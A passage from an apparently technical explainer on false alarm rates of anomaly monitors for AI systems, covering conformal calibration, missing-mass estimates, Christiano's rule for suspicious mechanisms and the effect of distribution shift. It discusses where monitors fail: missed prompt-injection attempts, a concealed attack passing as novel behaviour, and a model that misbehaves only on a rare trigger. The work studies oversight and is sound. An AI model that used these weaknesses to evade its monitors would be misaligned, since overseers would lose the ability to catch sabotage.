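and has a mean of k/(n + 1), in agreement with the average guarantee. Bates and colleagues credit the result to Vovk, who expressed it in terms of the binomial distribution.

When the threshold is the highest calibration score, k is 1. The true rate then exceeds x only if none of the n calibration scores landed in the top fraction x of the distribution, which has probability (1 − x)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives x ≈ 3/n. With a million calibration inputs, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about three in a million, but there is a 37% chance that it is above one in a million. Xu's phrase "order of" is therefore accurate, but the figure itself is not a safe upper limit for a particular developer.

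**Example – Nine developers in ten**

If many developers each drew 1,000 calibration inputs and set the threshold at the tenth largest score, their true false alarm rates would average 1%, but about nine in ten would have a rate between 0.5% and 1.6%. A developer who wants 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1% must use the fifth largest score instead. This lowers the average rate to 0.5% but makes the monitor less sensitive.

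The relative spread shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(nα), where nα is the expected number of calibration scores above the threshold, so low targets need much more data. According to Bates and colleagues, a developer with 1,600 calibration inputs and a target of 10% is very unlikely to have a true rate above 12%. With the same inputs and a target of 1%, a true rate above 1.5% is quite possible.

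The table gives the smallest calibration set that allows any alarms under each kind of guarantee. The last column follows from the condition (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

| Target false alarm rate | Inputs needed for the average guarantee | Inputs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| One in a million | 999,999 | About 3 million |

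*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) applied the same condition to activation monitors for AI agents. One test setting, in which agents operated business software through a browser, supplied only 23 independent legitimate cases for calibration. This was too few even for a target of 10%, so the monitor had no valid threshold. Gao reported that outcome rather than a false alarm rate of zero.

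Developers who choose the threshold after seeing the scores need a bound that holds for every threshold at once. Bates and colleagues obtain one by increasing the p-values. With 1,000 calibration inputs and 90% confidence, a p-value of about 0.025 becomes about 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to about 0.0046. The monitor therefore flags fewer inputs, both legitimate and harmful.

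These stronger guarantees require draws to be independent, not just exchangeable. Suppose a jar holds 100 sweets, exactly one of them black, and someone eats 99 in random order. Averaged over all possible orders, the last sweet is black with probability 1/100. But given the 99 sweets already eaten, that probability is either 0 or 1, so the average guarantee is correct but not useful for the particular case.

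### From a rate to a number of alarms

A low false alarm rate can still produce frequent alarms. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes a detector that checks sensor data every ten seconds with a target false alarm rate of 0.001. Under normal conditions, it will raise a false alarm about once every three hours.

The false alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per step or per task. An agent may take many steps to complete one task, and a single alarm can stop the task. Gao calculates that if each of ten steps has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless task has a 40% chance of at least one. A developer who wants to limit the share of harmless tasks that the monitor interrupts should therefore calibrate on whole tasks. *Failure Prediction and Classification* does this by using the highest score from each successful robot episode as one calibration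 score.

#### A fixed threshold

Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the highest of a million calibration scores and never changes it. Each new legitimate input then has at most a 1 in 1,000,001 chance of raising an alarm. Over the next billion inputs, the expected number of false alarms is at most about 1,000.

The number of false alarms is uncertain because the monitor applies the same threshold to every input. If the highest calibration score happens to be low, the monitor will raise too many alarms throughout the deployment. The Beta distribution with k = 1 gives about a 5% chance of more than 3,000 false alarms and about a 5% chance of fewer than 50.

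Exchangeability also gives the probability that the monitor raises no false alarms. If no scores tie, this happens when the highest of the n calibration scores and m new scores is a calibration score, which has probability n/(n + m). With a million calibration inputs, the probability is one half over a million legitimate new inputs and about one in a thousand over a billion.

#### A threshold that rises after each review

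Now suppose that people review every flagged input and add it to the calibration set if it was legitimate. An alarm then requires a score higher than all previous ones, including those from deployment. For the j-th input overall, counting the original million, the probability is 1/j. The expected number of false alarms over the next billion inputs is the sum of these probabilities:

1/1,000,001 + 1/1,000,002 + … + 1/1,001,000,000 ≈ ln(1,001) ≈ 6.9

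So the developer can expect about seven false alarms instead of 1,000. Reviewers only need to look at the flagged inputs, because inputs that score below the threshold can't change the maximum. Alarms also become rarer over time. The first million new inputs produce about 0.7 false alarms on average, and it takes another two million to produce the next 0.7.

The reduction comes with a loss of sensitivity to harmful inputs, because every false alarm raises the threshold. If the scores follow a Gaussian distribution, the highest of a million scores is typically a little under five standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of a billion is about six. A harmful input that scores 5.5 standard deviations above the mean would probably set off the monitor at the start of the deployment but not at the end.

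Some monitors automatically adjust the threshold, without review, to keep the share of flagged inputs constant. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) shows that this adjustment holds the false alarm rate steady but also compensates for slow changes of any kind. A fault that resembles harmless drift can therefore go undetected while the alarm rate stays exactly on target.

### Limiting the share of alarms that are false

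None of these bounds limits the share of alarms that are false. In the earlier example of 100,000 legitimate inputs and ten harmful ones, a false alarm rate of 1% meant that about 99% of alarms were false. If the monitor can process inputs in batches, the developer can control this share with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The procedure sorts the m p-values in a batch from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/m, and flags the k inputs with the lowest p-values.

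The usual proof for this procedure requires independent p-values. Conformal p-values from one calibration set are not independent, because they all tend to be low if the calibration scores are low. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still keeps the expected share of false alarms at or below α if the legitimate inputs are independent of one another and of the calibration data. The expected share is again an average over possible calibration sets.

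For the batch in the example, a developer might accept that 10% of alarms will be false. The procedure then flags the ten harmful inputs only if their p-values are at most 0.1 × 10/100,010, or about one in 100,000. The calibration set must therefore contain about 100,000 inputs. With only 1,000, the lowest possible p-value is about one in 1,000, and the procedure will almost certainly flag nothing.

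### Conditions for the bound

The bound requires legitimate inputs in deployment to come from the same distribution as the calibration set. If they don't, the proof fails at the step that treats all scores as equally likely to be the highest, and the true false alarm rate can be far above α. In one of Gao's experiments, thresholds intended for a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on the test cases, which Gao attributes to a mismatch between calibration and test.

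The bound holds only if nobody chooses inputs in response to the monitor. A user who discovers what triggers alarms could overwhelm the reviewers by sending thousands of harmless requests that trigger them. A customer with no bad intent may also rephrase a blocked request several times, so that one false alarm leads to several more.

Xu's assumption that the trusted set contains no bad behaviour mainly protects against missed detections. If the calibration set includes a harmful case with a very high score, a threshold set at the maximum calibration score will be at least that high. The monitor will then raise fewer false alarms than the bound allows, but it will miss similar harm in deployment.

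#### Uneven rates across groups

Even when all these conditions hold, the bound applies only to legitimate inputs as a whole, so the false alarm rate for a particular group can exceed it. Vovk gives the example of a method with a 5% error rate overall that is wrong for 10% of men and no women. Likewise, if 1% of legitimate requests are in Welsh, a monitor that flags all of them and no other legitimate requests still has a false alarm rate of 1%.

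To prevent this, the developer can compute p-values separately for each group, comparing Welsh requests only with Welsh calibration inputs. The bound then holds within each group, but each group needs enough calibration data. A 1% target for Welsh requires at least 99 Welsh inputs, or about 9,900 calibration inputs in total if the developer samples them at random. The developer also has to define the groups beforehand, and can't do so for a kind of request that nobody has anticipated.

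#### Missed detections

The bound does not indicate how many harmful inputs the monitor will catch. It would hold even if the monitor assigned each input a random score without using the activations. With a target false-alarm rate of 1%, such a monitor would flag about 1% of legitimate inputs and about 1% of harmful ones.

A score that ranks inputs well can also fail at the threshold needed to meet a target false alarm rate. Gao tested an activation monitor on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter malicious instructions hidden in tool results. The monitor ranked unsafe attempts above safe ones with an AUROC of 0.922, but at the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate, it detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt.

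## When legitimate behaviour has many rare causes

The bound of 1/(n + 1) holds for a monitor that flags only scores above every calibration score, but not for one that flags any mechanism missing from Xu's list of known mechanisms. The latter can raise hundreds of false alarms per million inputs, even after a million trusted samples from the same distribution.

The two monitors differ because at most one of n + 1 scores can be strictly higher than all the others, while hundreds of the n + 1 inputs can each be the only one of their kind. For example, a shop's AI assistant mostly answers questions about lost parcels. Questions about returning a piano, or about closing a dead relative's account, each come up about once in a million requests. If there are a thousand such kinds of request, each needing the assistant to work in a different way, together they make up about one request in a thousand.

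### The probability of kinds not yet seen

The missing mass is the total probability of all kinds of event not yet observed. If the monitor flags every such kind, and all of them are legitimate, its false alarm rate equals the missing mass.

Suppose there are N kinds with probabilities p₁, …, p_N, and the developer draws n independent samples. Kind i is absent from all of them with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, and in that case it adds pᵢ to the missing mass. The expected missing mass is therefore

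Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

A common kind adds almost nothing to this sum because the samples almost certainly include it, and an extremely rare kind adds almost nothing because pᵢ is so small. The kinds in between matter most. Setting the derivative of p(1 − p)ⁿ to zero shows that a term is largest when p = 1/(n + 1), where it is slightly less than 1/(e·n), with e ≈ 2.718. There are N terms, so the expected missing mass is at most

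N/(e·n)

Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, prove this bound and show that it can't be improved by much.

**Example – A thousand kinds and a million samples**

With N = 1,000 and n = 1,000,000, the bound is about 0.037%, or 368 in a million. Some distributions come very close to this bound. Suppose one kind of request is very common and each of the other 999 has a probability of one in a million. Each rare kind has a 37% chance of being absent from the trusted set, so about 368 of them will be missing from the list. Over the next million legitimate requests, the developer should expect about 368 false alarms instead of one. Bringing the bound down to one in a million would take about 368 million samples.

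These figures are averages over possible trusted sets. *On the Concentration of the Missing Mass* (2012) shows that the missing mass for a single set exceeds its expected value by more than ε with probability at most exp(−nε²). With a million samples and a thousand kinds, the developer can be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below about 0.21%.

The conformal bound also applies to this monitor but helps little. Suppose the anomaly score is 1 for an unlisted kind and 0 for a listed one. In a separate calibration set of a million inputs, about 368 will score 1, so every input of an unlisted kind gets a p-value of about 0.037%. The monitor then meets a target false alarm rate of one in a million by never raising an alarm. In this example, the developer can't both flag every unlisted kind and keep false alarms to one in a million.

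### Counting the kinds seen once

To use the bound N/(e·n), a developer has to know how many kinds there are, and a sample may not reveal this. Efron and Thisted (1976) studied Shakespeare's works, which contain 31,534 different words. They estimated that he knew at least 35,000 more, but concluded that the works could not give an upper limit. If the number of kinds is unlimited, there is no general bound on the missing mass. It still shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, but Berend and Kontorovich prove that for some distributions it shrinks arbitrarily slowly.

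The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass does not require N:

number of kinds seen exactly once / n

The estimate works because the inputs are exchangeable, so each of n + 1 inputs is equally likely to be the only one of its kind. The probability that the newest input is of a new kind therefore equals the expected share of the n + 1 inputs that are the only ones of their kind. The developer can't yet count the newest input, but the share among the first n is almost the same on average.

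In *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, Good (1953) published the method for estimating the chance that the next animal in a survey belongs to a new species, and credited Alan Turing with the central formula. In *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, McAllester and Schapire (2000) recount that Turing developed the formula while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher. Operators chose three-letter sequences from a book that listed them in random order. The book tended to open where its binding was creased, so they often picked a sequence that someone had used before, and Turing wanted to know how likely such a repeat was.

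**Example – Reasons that occur once**

A developer sorts a million trusted inputs by the mechanism the model used, and finds that 370 mechanisms occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the false alarm rate is 370/1,000,000, or 0.037%.

In the earlier example, about 368 of the 999 rare kinds should occur once and about 368 should not occur at all. The estimate is therefore about right, even if the developer doesn't know there are a thousand kinds.

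Rare kinds can together be much more common than one in n. Shakespeare's works contain roughly 885,000 words, of which 14,376 occur only once, so the estimated chance that one more word would be new is about 1.6%, or one in 62. A monitor that flagged every new word would raise thousands of times as many alarms as a one-in-n rate would produce.

The average of the Good–Turing estimate differs from the average missing mass by at most 1/n, but the error for one trusted set can be much larger. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case expected squared error between 0.608/n and 0.618/n. With a million samples, the typical error is about 780 in a million for the least favourable distribution, but only about 27 in a million for the distribution with 999 rare kinds.

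A guarantee that covers all distributions needs a wide margin. With a million samples and 95% confidence, the upper bound of McAllester and Schapire is the Good–Turing estimate plus 0.92 percentage points. A developer can often get a tighter bound by keeping some trusted inputs separate. For example, the developer could build the list from 500,000 inputs and check the other 500,000 against it. If all of the second 500,000 use listed mechanisms, the developer can be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below about six in a million. Adding the second half to the list afterwards cannot raise the rate.

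### How finely to divide the kinds

All these figures depend on what counts as a kind. Suppose a developer describes each input by yes-or-no details, such as whether it mentions money, and each detail is independent of the others and equally likely to be present or absent. Each additional detail then doubles the number of kinds.

| Details in the description | Number of kinds | Expected false alarm rate after a million samples |
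|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | Practically zero |
| 20 | About 1 million | 39% |
| 30 | About 1 billion | 99.9% |

Berend and Kontorovich prove that the same happens with any starting distribution. If one keeps splitting every kind into two equally likely halves while the number of samples stays the same, the expected missing mass approaches 1. When inputs are described finely enough, every input is new, and the bound guarantees only that the false alarm rate is at most 100%.

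The same choice arises for a monitor that measures distance. Maurer (2022), in *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces*, considers a detector that flags any point more than a distance r from every trusted point. Its false alarm rate is again a missing mass, and the Good–Turing estimate becomes the share of trusted points more than r from all the others. A small r has the same effect as a fine division into kinds.

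When each input has thousands of activations, the false alarm rate can also depend on a single trusted input. Maurer gives an example in which nearly all the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 in a space with very many dimensions. Random points on such a sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, so a detector that flags any point more than r = 1.2 from every trusted point will flag nearly every new one. But if the trusted set also includes the centre, which is 1 away from every point on the sphere, the detector flags nothing. Two developers with almost identical trusted sets could therefore have false alarm rates of nearly 100% and zero. Maurer shows that the rate is more stable when the data vary in few effective dimensions, which he considers a reasonable assumption for much real data.

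#### The journalist and the coup

Filan's example of an AI journalist covering a coup shows how coarse the division between in-distribution and out-of-distribution anomalies can be. He assumed that the distribution of possible news never changes, so the problem is in-distribution. Even then, something will eventually happen that was not in the first million samples. If the monitor flags the AI's response to that event, the AI can't cover the story, but if it lets new responses through, it might also let through a concealed attack.

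Xu replied that the world is "combinatorially vast", so one should ask why every input isn't completely new to the AI. He tentatively answered that a trained model abstracts and applies forms of reasoning that are valid for many different stories. As with adding larger numbers, a journalist can apply a familiar method to new material. Whether the subject is a coup or a football match, the journalist can look at what the cameras show, describe it and send the text to the newspaper.

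If Xu is right, N should be the number of ways of reporting, not the number of possible events. Suppose the AI has 200 ways of reporting and the trusted set contains a million stories. Even if every story is unique, the expected false alarm rate is at most 200/(e × 1,000,000), or about 74 in a million.

Nobody knows how often false alarms would occur. Xu called his answer "handwavy", and Filan remained sceptical. Researchers at ARC also disagreed. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a former ARC researcher predicts constant false alarms in the vault, set off whenever a robber brings a slightly different drilling machine. Colleagues thought that it would take something more outlandish. The researcher also questions whether this disagreement is meaningful, because nobody has a working algorithm whose alarms could settle it.

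### Christiano's rule for suspicious reasons

A list of known mechanisms also fails if the trusted set contains bad behaviour, since the bad mechanism is then on the list. In the appendix to ARC's original proposal, Christiano describes a rule that tolerates a small amount of bad behaviour in the trusted set. The developer needs to know that bad mechanisms together account for at most a small share ε of the effect, such as the diamond appearing on camera, but doesn't need to know which mechanisms are bad.

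In the simplest case, the diamond can appear for N separate reasons, exactly one of which applies to each input. Let q₁, …, q_N, which sum to 1, be each reason's share of the cases where the diamond appears. These shares come from an explanation of how the model works, so a reason that never occurred in the trusted set, such as sensor tampering, can still have a small share.

Christiano calls a set of reasons "plausibly good" if it explains at least 1 − ε of the effect. Any such set could be the complete set of good reasons, because the reasons it leaves out together account for at most ε of the effect. The monitor flags a new input if at least one plausibly good set fails to explain it.

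Suppose the diamond appears on an input for reason k. A set of reasons fails to explain this input if it leaves out k. The largest such set contains all the other reasons and explains 1 − q_k of the effect. It is plausibly good if 1 − q_k ≥ 1 − ε, which means q_k ≤ ε. The monitor therefore flags every input on which the diamond appears for a reason with a share of at most ε.

All the bad reasons are among these, because their total share is at most ε. So if the explanation is correct and ε is large enough, the monitor doesn't miss any of them. It also flags every good reason that is equally rare. There are at most N such reasons, each with a share of at most ε, so the false alarm rate is at most

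N·ε

**Example – Five reasons for the same picture**

A developer sets ε at 0.01%, and the diamond appears on camera for five reasons.

| Reason | Share of cases | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes | 95% | No |
| A lock stops a thief | 4.9% | No |
| A siren scares a thief away | 0.088% | No |
| The power fails and a backup camera takes over | 0.008% | Yes |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.004% | Yes |

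Either of the last two reasons could be bad, so the monitor flags both. They can't both be bad, because their total share of 0.012% exceeds ε. The false alarm rate is about 0.008%, well below the bound of 5 × 0.01% = 0.05%.

The monitor can flag more than a share ε of inputs, even though ε limits the share of bad reasons, because each rare reason is suspicious on its own and the false alarms add up. In Christiano's extreme case, the diamond appears on camera because of a billion equally important types of object permanence (objects continuing to exist from one moment to the next), and ε is one in a billion. Each type has a share of exactly ε, so the monitor can't distinguish any of them from sensor tampering. It flags every input, and the false alarm rate reaches the bound of N·ε = 100%.

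The table compares the highest expected false alarm rate for a list built from a million samples with the bound for Christiano's rule.

| Number of reasons | List of known reasons, a million samples | Christiano's rule, ε = one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.037% | 0.0001% |
| 1 million | 37% | 0.1% |
| 1 billion | 99.9% | 100% |

Christiano's rule does better in the first two rows because it requires the developer to know more. The developer must have an explanation that gives the probability of reasons too rare to sample, and grounds to believe that the bad reasons have a total probability of at most one in a billion.

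#### Two remedies

Christiano's first remedy is to make ε small enough. In the extreme case, if ε were one in two billion, every type of object permanence would be above the limit, and the monitor would flag none of them. However, the developer would then need to be sure that bad reasons account for less than ε. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, people would have to check about six billion samples and find no bad cases. Christiano relies instead on careful preparation of the training set.

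The second remedy is to ask the AI for a distribution over plans that more closely matches the usual distribution over reasons. If the AI proposes a single plan that relies on type 79927168, some plausibly good set explains none of the plan's success. But if it proposes a large collection of plans that use the billion types in their usual proportions, every plausibly good set explains at least 1 − ε of the collection's success. A collection that relied mainly on tampering would still fail the test. This remedy requires the AI to use each reason roughly as often as it normally occurs, so the AI may be unable to favour a rare but legitimate plan that best suits the situation. It also doesn't help if the rare reason comes from a user's request rather than the AI's choice of plan.

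Christiano considered these in-distribution false alarms "extremely manageable". If the reasons are separate, this holds when N is much smaller than 1/ε, but nobody has measured N for a large model. He also acknowledged that real explanations do not divide neatly into separate reasons, and warned that the rule depends on which divisions it allows. Choosing a set of reasons should be like picking terms from a sum, not freely sorting individual cases into good and bad. If a set could leave out any single input, that input would count as its own rare reason, and the monitor would flag everything.

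The rule has not become a working method. In a later ARC overview, one of its researchers writes that nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, and that the work is "mostly on the back burner". Christiano was more concerned about false alarms after a change in distribution.

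## What a change in the inputs does to the bound

Christiano's concern has a simple mathematical basis. If a monitor flags any legitimate inputs at all, there is a possible deployment in which it flags every legitimate input. Developers can still get a bound, but they have to assume something about how deployment will differ from testing.

### Why no bound holds for every deployment

Let P be the distribution of legitimate inputs in testing and Q their distribution in deployment. Let A be the set of legitimate inputs that the monitor flags. The false alarm rate is P(A) in testing and Q(A) in deployment. Calibration keeps P(A) at or below the target α but does not limit Q(A). If every legitimate input in deployment comes from A, then Q(A) = 1, however small P(A) is.

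A monitor could avoid this problem by flagging each input with some probability instead of always or never. In the worst deployment, users keep sending the legitimate input that the monitor is most likely to flag. To guarantee a false-positive rate of at most α in every deployment, the monitor must therefore flag each legitimate input with a probability of at most α. This makes a novelty score nearly useless, because if a harmful input has the same score as some legitimate one, the monitor also flags the harmful input with a probability of at most α.

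Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) reach a similar conclusion in *Beyond Perturbations* about classifiers that can decline to answer. They explain that there can be no absolute limit on the share of new inputs such a classifier rejects, and that it should sometimes reject many.

The worst case can happen without an attacker. In the earlier example of a shop's AI assistant, about one request in a million was about returning a piano. If a manufacturer recalls a piano and the shop uses the assistant to run the recall helpline, nearly every request will be about returning a piano, and a monitor that flags such requests will flag almost everything. Much smaller changes in the inputs can also cause trouble.

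**Example – A new tool**

A developer calibrates a monitor to a false alarm rate of 0.01% and then gives the model access to a calendar. Soon 1% of legitimate requests use the calendar, and the monitor flags all of them. The overall false alarm rate is

0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 1.01%

which is about a hundred times the target. With 100,000 legitimate requests a day, the number of false alarms rises from ten to about 1,010.

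A stricter threshold might not help. If the developer lowers the target false alarm rate to 0.001% but the calendar requests still score above the new threshold, the actual rate remains about 1%. With the original target, a new kind of request that the monitor always flags would double the false alarm rate even if it made up only one request in 10,000.

### Limiting the total change

One way to restore a bound is to assume that the distribution changes only a little overall. The total variation distance d between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of inputs. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never produce the same input. Since A is one such set, its probability can't rise by more than d:

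Q(A) ≤ α + d

In the calendar example, d is 1%, so the bound is 1.01%, almost exactly the true rate. The developer only needs to know that new inputs will make up at most 1% of the total, not which inputs will be new. Sometimes the developer can control this share. If the developer at first lets only one legitimate request in a thousand use the calendar, and nothing else changes, the false alarm rate is at most 0.11%.

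Measuring d is much harder when many things change at once. Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024) note in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that existing general-purpose tests of whether two distributions are close need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A monitor that reads 4,096 activations therefore cannot use these tests.

However, the false alarm rate depends only on the anomaly scores, so we only need to compare their distributions. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) makes this point for prediction errors. The distance between the score distributions is never larger than the distance between the input distributions, and it can be much smaller. For example, an AI journalist may cover events next year that never came up in testing, so d is 1 for the stories. If the AI reports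 them in its usual way, as Xu hoped, the scores may hardly change, but the developer would still have to predict this before deployment.

### Limiting how much more common any input becomes

Alternatively, a developer can assume that no legitimate input becomes more than K times as likely as it was in testing. In other words, the density ratio Q(x)/P(x) is at most K for every legitimate input x. Adding up the probabilities of the flagged inputs gives

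Q(A) = Σ Q(x) ≤ Σ K·P(x) = K·P(A) ≤ K·α

where both sums run over the inputs in A.

**Example – Tax season**

Questions about tax make up 0.1% of legitimate requests in testing. Before the filing deadline they rise to 20%, while the questions themselves stay the same. K is therefore 200, and a monitor calibrated to a false alarm rate of 0.01% in testing has a rate of at most 2% before the deadline.

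The rate reaches 2% if every false alarm in testing was on a tax question. In that case the monitor flags one tax question in ten, and a tenth of 20% is 2%. If tax questions are no more likely to cause false alarms than other requests, the rate doesn't rise.

To keep the rate at 0.01% in the worst case, the developer would have to divide the target by 200, to one in two million, which would require about two million calibration inputs.

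The two assumptions suit different changes. The calendar requests never occurred in testing, so their density ratio is infinite and K·α gives no bound. For the tax questions, the total variation distance d is 19.9 percentage points, so α + d gives a bound of 19.91%, about ten times the bound from K·α.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a result that allows a developer to combine the two approaches. Choose any K, and separate the legitimate inputs in deployment into those with a density ratio of at most K and the rest. The former contribute at most K·α to the false alarm rate, and the latter contribute at most their total share of the inputs:

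Q(A) ≤ K·α + (share of inputs with a ratio above K)

| Change, with α = 0.01% | α + d | K·α | Combined bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new tool takes 1% of traffic | 1.01% | No bound | 1.01% |
| Tax questions rise from 0.1% to 20% | 19.91% | 2% | 2% |
| Both, with tax questions at 20% and the tool at 1% | 20.91% | No bound | 3% |

#### Rare failures can multiply too

The same calculation applies to failures of the monitored model. If a catastrophe has probability p in testing and the inputs that cause it become K times as common, its probability rises to K·p. A developer who tests a billion inputs and sees no catastrophe can be 95% confident that p is below about three in a billion, but a density ratio of a million could raise that bound to 0.3%. According to Hilton, this effect is the main reason ARC works on low probability estimation, which seeks ways to estimate such small probabilities.

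In ARC's plan, researchers could write a distribution of inputs, such as news stories from the future with the president's name chosen at random, and estimate how often a model would fail on those inputs without having to find the exact one that makes it misbehave. They would then select models with a low estimated probability of failure.

Hilton and his colleagues tested some early methods on language models with one to four layers. The "catastrophe" was the model ranking a particular word, such as "tree", as the most likely next word. They selected words for which the probability of this was between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and gave each method about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. The best methods sampled from inputs altered to make the word more likely, then corrected for the alteration. A method that used the model's internal activity did worse than these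 but better than random sampling.

Even a perfect estimate would apply only to the distribution the researchers wrote down. Christiano gives the example of an AI that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of a particular 2,048-bit number. Nobody knows these factors yet, so any distribution researchers can write down gives them almost no probability. If someone later finds and publishes them, the AI could see them every day.

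### Reweighting the calibration set

If a developer knows how the distribution will change, it is possible to correct the threshold instead of accepting a higher false alarm rate. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration input a weight equal to its density ratio, w(x) = Q(x)/P(x). An input that will be 200 times as common in deployment then counts 200 times as much. They use the weights to construct ranges for predictions, and the equivalent conformal p-value for a monitor is

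p = (w(x) + total weight of calibration inputs that score at least as high as x) / (w(x) + total weight of all calibration inputs)

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value. With the correct weights, the probability of a false alarm in deployment is again at most α. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the threshold falls if inputs with low scores become more common and rises if inputs with high scores do.

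Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They aimed for ranges that would contain the true noise level 90% of the time, and averaged the results over 5,000 random divisions of the data. Without a change in distribution, ordinary conformal ranges contained the true value 90.2% of the time. When the researchers made some kinds of measurement more common in the test data, this fell to 82.2%. Weighting with the true density ratios brought the average back to 90.8%, although the results varied more from one division to another.

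They vary more because a few calibration inputs carry much of the weight. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

(Σ w(xᵢ))² / Σ w(xᵢ)²

which equals n if all the weights are the same and shrinks as they become less equal.

**Example – Weights for tax season**

A developer has 100,000 calibration inputs, of which 100 are tax questions. Each tax question gets a weight of 200, and each of the other inputs gets a weight of about 0.8 because those inputs will be less common. The effective sample size is only about 2,460.

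The total weight is still 100,000, so the smallest possible p-value for a new tax question is 200/100,200, or about 0.2%. If the target is 0.01%, no tax question can raise an alarm, whatever the model does with it. To make an alarm possible, the developer needs about two million calibration inputs, the same number as before.

The p-value of any input approaches 1 as its density ratio grows. The method therefore handles a sharp rise in legitimate requests partly by no longer flagging them, so it will also miss sabotage among them. The ratio isn't finite for the calendar requests, and the guarantee assumes that every kind of input in deployment could also have appeared in the calibration set. *KMM-CP* (2026) states the guarantee with the same condition.

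The developer also has to know the density ratios. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest estimating them using a large set of unlabelled inputs from the new distribution, but a developer usually has no such set before deployment. If harmful inputs are common in that set, they will receive large weights, which makes them harder to flag. Barber and colleagues add that the weighted method can lose its guarantee even if the distribution hasn't changed, because incorrect weights can shift a threshold that was already correct.

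### Calibrating each group separately

A developer who can't predict how common each kind of request will be can calculate conformal p-values separately for each group. This was the remedy for a monitor that flagged every request in Welsh, and it also protects against changes in the mix of groups. Let q_g be the share of legitimate inputs in deployment that belong to group g, and r_g the false alarm rate within the group. The overall rate is

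Σ q_g·r_g

The shares add up to 1, so if r_g is at most α in every group, the overall rate is at most α for any mix. Tax questions could rise from 0.1% of requests to 20% or 100% without breaking the bound, and the developer wouldn't need to know about the increase beforehand.

Each group still needs its own trusted data, here at least 9,999 tax questions for a target of 0.01%, but the developer can collect these directly instead of relying on a random sample. A developer could likewise test the calendar before its release and make calendar requests a separate group, if people can confirm the model handles them properly.

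The bound also requires the inputs within each group to keep the same distribution. If a new tax law leads people to ask different questions, the false alarm rate for the tax group can rise.

*Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) extends this approach beyond fixed groups. The developer chooses a class of possible shifts in advance, and the guarantee covers every shift in the class. Groups are a simple case, in which the density ratio is constant within each group but can differ between groups. A larger class protects against more changes but constrains the monitor more. If the class includes every possible shift, the impossibility argument applies again, and the monitor can flag each legitimate input with probability at most α.

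### Giving recent inputs more weight

Some changes happen slowly, as users gradually adopt new habits. Barber and colleagues give a bound for this situation that doesn't require the density ratios. The developer gives the i-th calibration input a fixed weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, usually higher for recent inputs, and gives the new input a weight of 1. The false alarm rate is then at most

α + Σ wᵢ·dᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

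Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the whole data sequence and its distribution after the new input swaps places with the i-th calibration input. Barber and colleagues call the second term a bound on the coverage gap, because they study how often a predicted range covers the true value. For a monitor, the same term bounds the excess in the false alarm rate.

If the data are exchangeable, a swap leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so the gap is zero for any choice of weights. If the inputs are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the two inputs. With equal weights and a single sudden change of size d, this gives a bound of nearly α + 2d, which is weaker than α + d. The formula's advantage is that it allows each calibration input to come from a different distribution.

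**Example – Slow drift**

A developer has 10,000 independent calibration inputs, collected in order, and wants a false alarm rate of 0.1%. With each new input, the distribution moves by a total variation distance of at most one in a million.

If all the weights are equal, the excess can be up to 1%, so the rate is at most 1.1%. If each input's weight is 0.999 times the weight of the input after it, the excess is at most about 0.2%, so the rate is at most about 0.3%.

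The weights now add up to only about 1,000, including the weight of the new input. The smallest possible p-value is therefore about 0.1%, so the developer can't choose a lower target. With equal weights, the smallest possible p-value would have been about 0.01%.

Barber and colleagues tested the weighted method on records of electricity use in Australia, with a target of ranges that contain the true value 90% of the time. Ordinary conformal ranges fell far short of that target over a long period, while the weighted method stayed close to it.

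This approach requires a steady supply of trusted inputs, so someone has to keep confirming that the model handled recent inputs properly. It also does little about sudden changes, because on the day the calendar is released, even the most recent calibration inputs contain no calendar requests. The weights don't depend on what happened to earlier alarms, so a developer who wants to use that information needs a threshold that adjusts to feedback.

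### What learning theory promises

Learning theory offers guarantees that hold even if the deployment distribution is arbitrary, but they don't limit false alarms in deployment. The main framework is PQ learning, which Goldwasser and colleagues introduced for classifiers that can decline to answer. The learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled examples from Q, and produces a classifier together with a rule for rejecting inputs. With high probability, the result must satisfy two conditions:

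- the rule rejects at most a small share ε of inputs from P
- the classifier accepts and mislabels at most a small share of inputs from Q.

Neither condition limits the share of inputs from Q that the rule rejects. If P and Q do not overlap, the classifier can satisfy both conditions by rejecting every input from Q.

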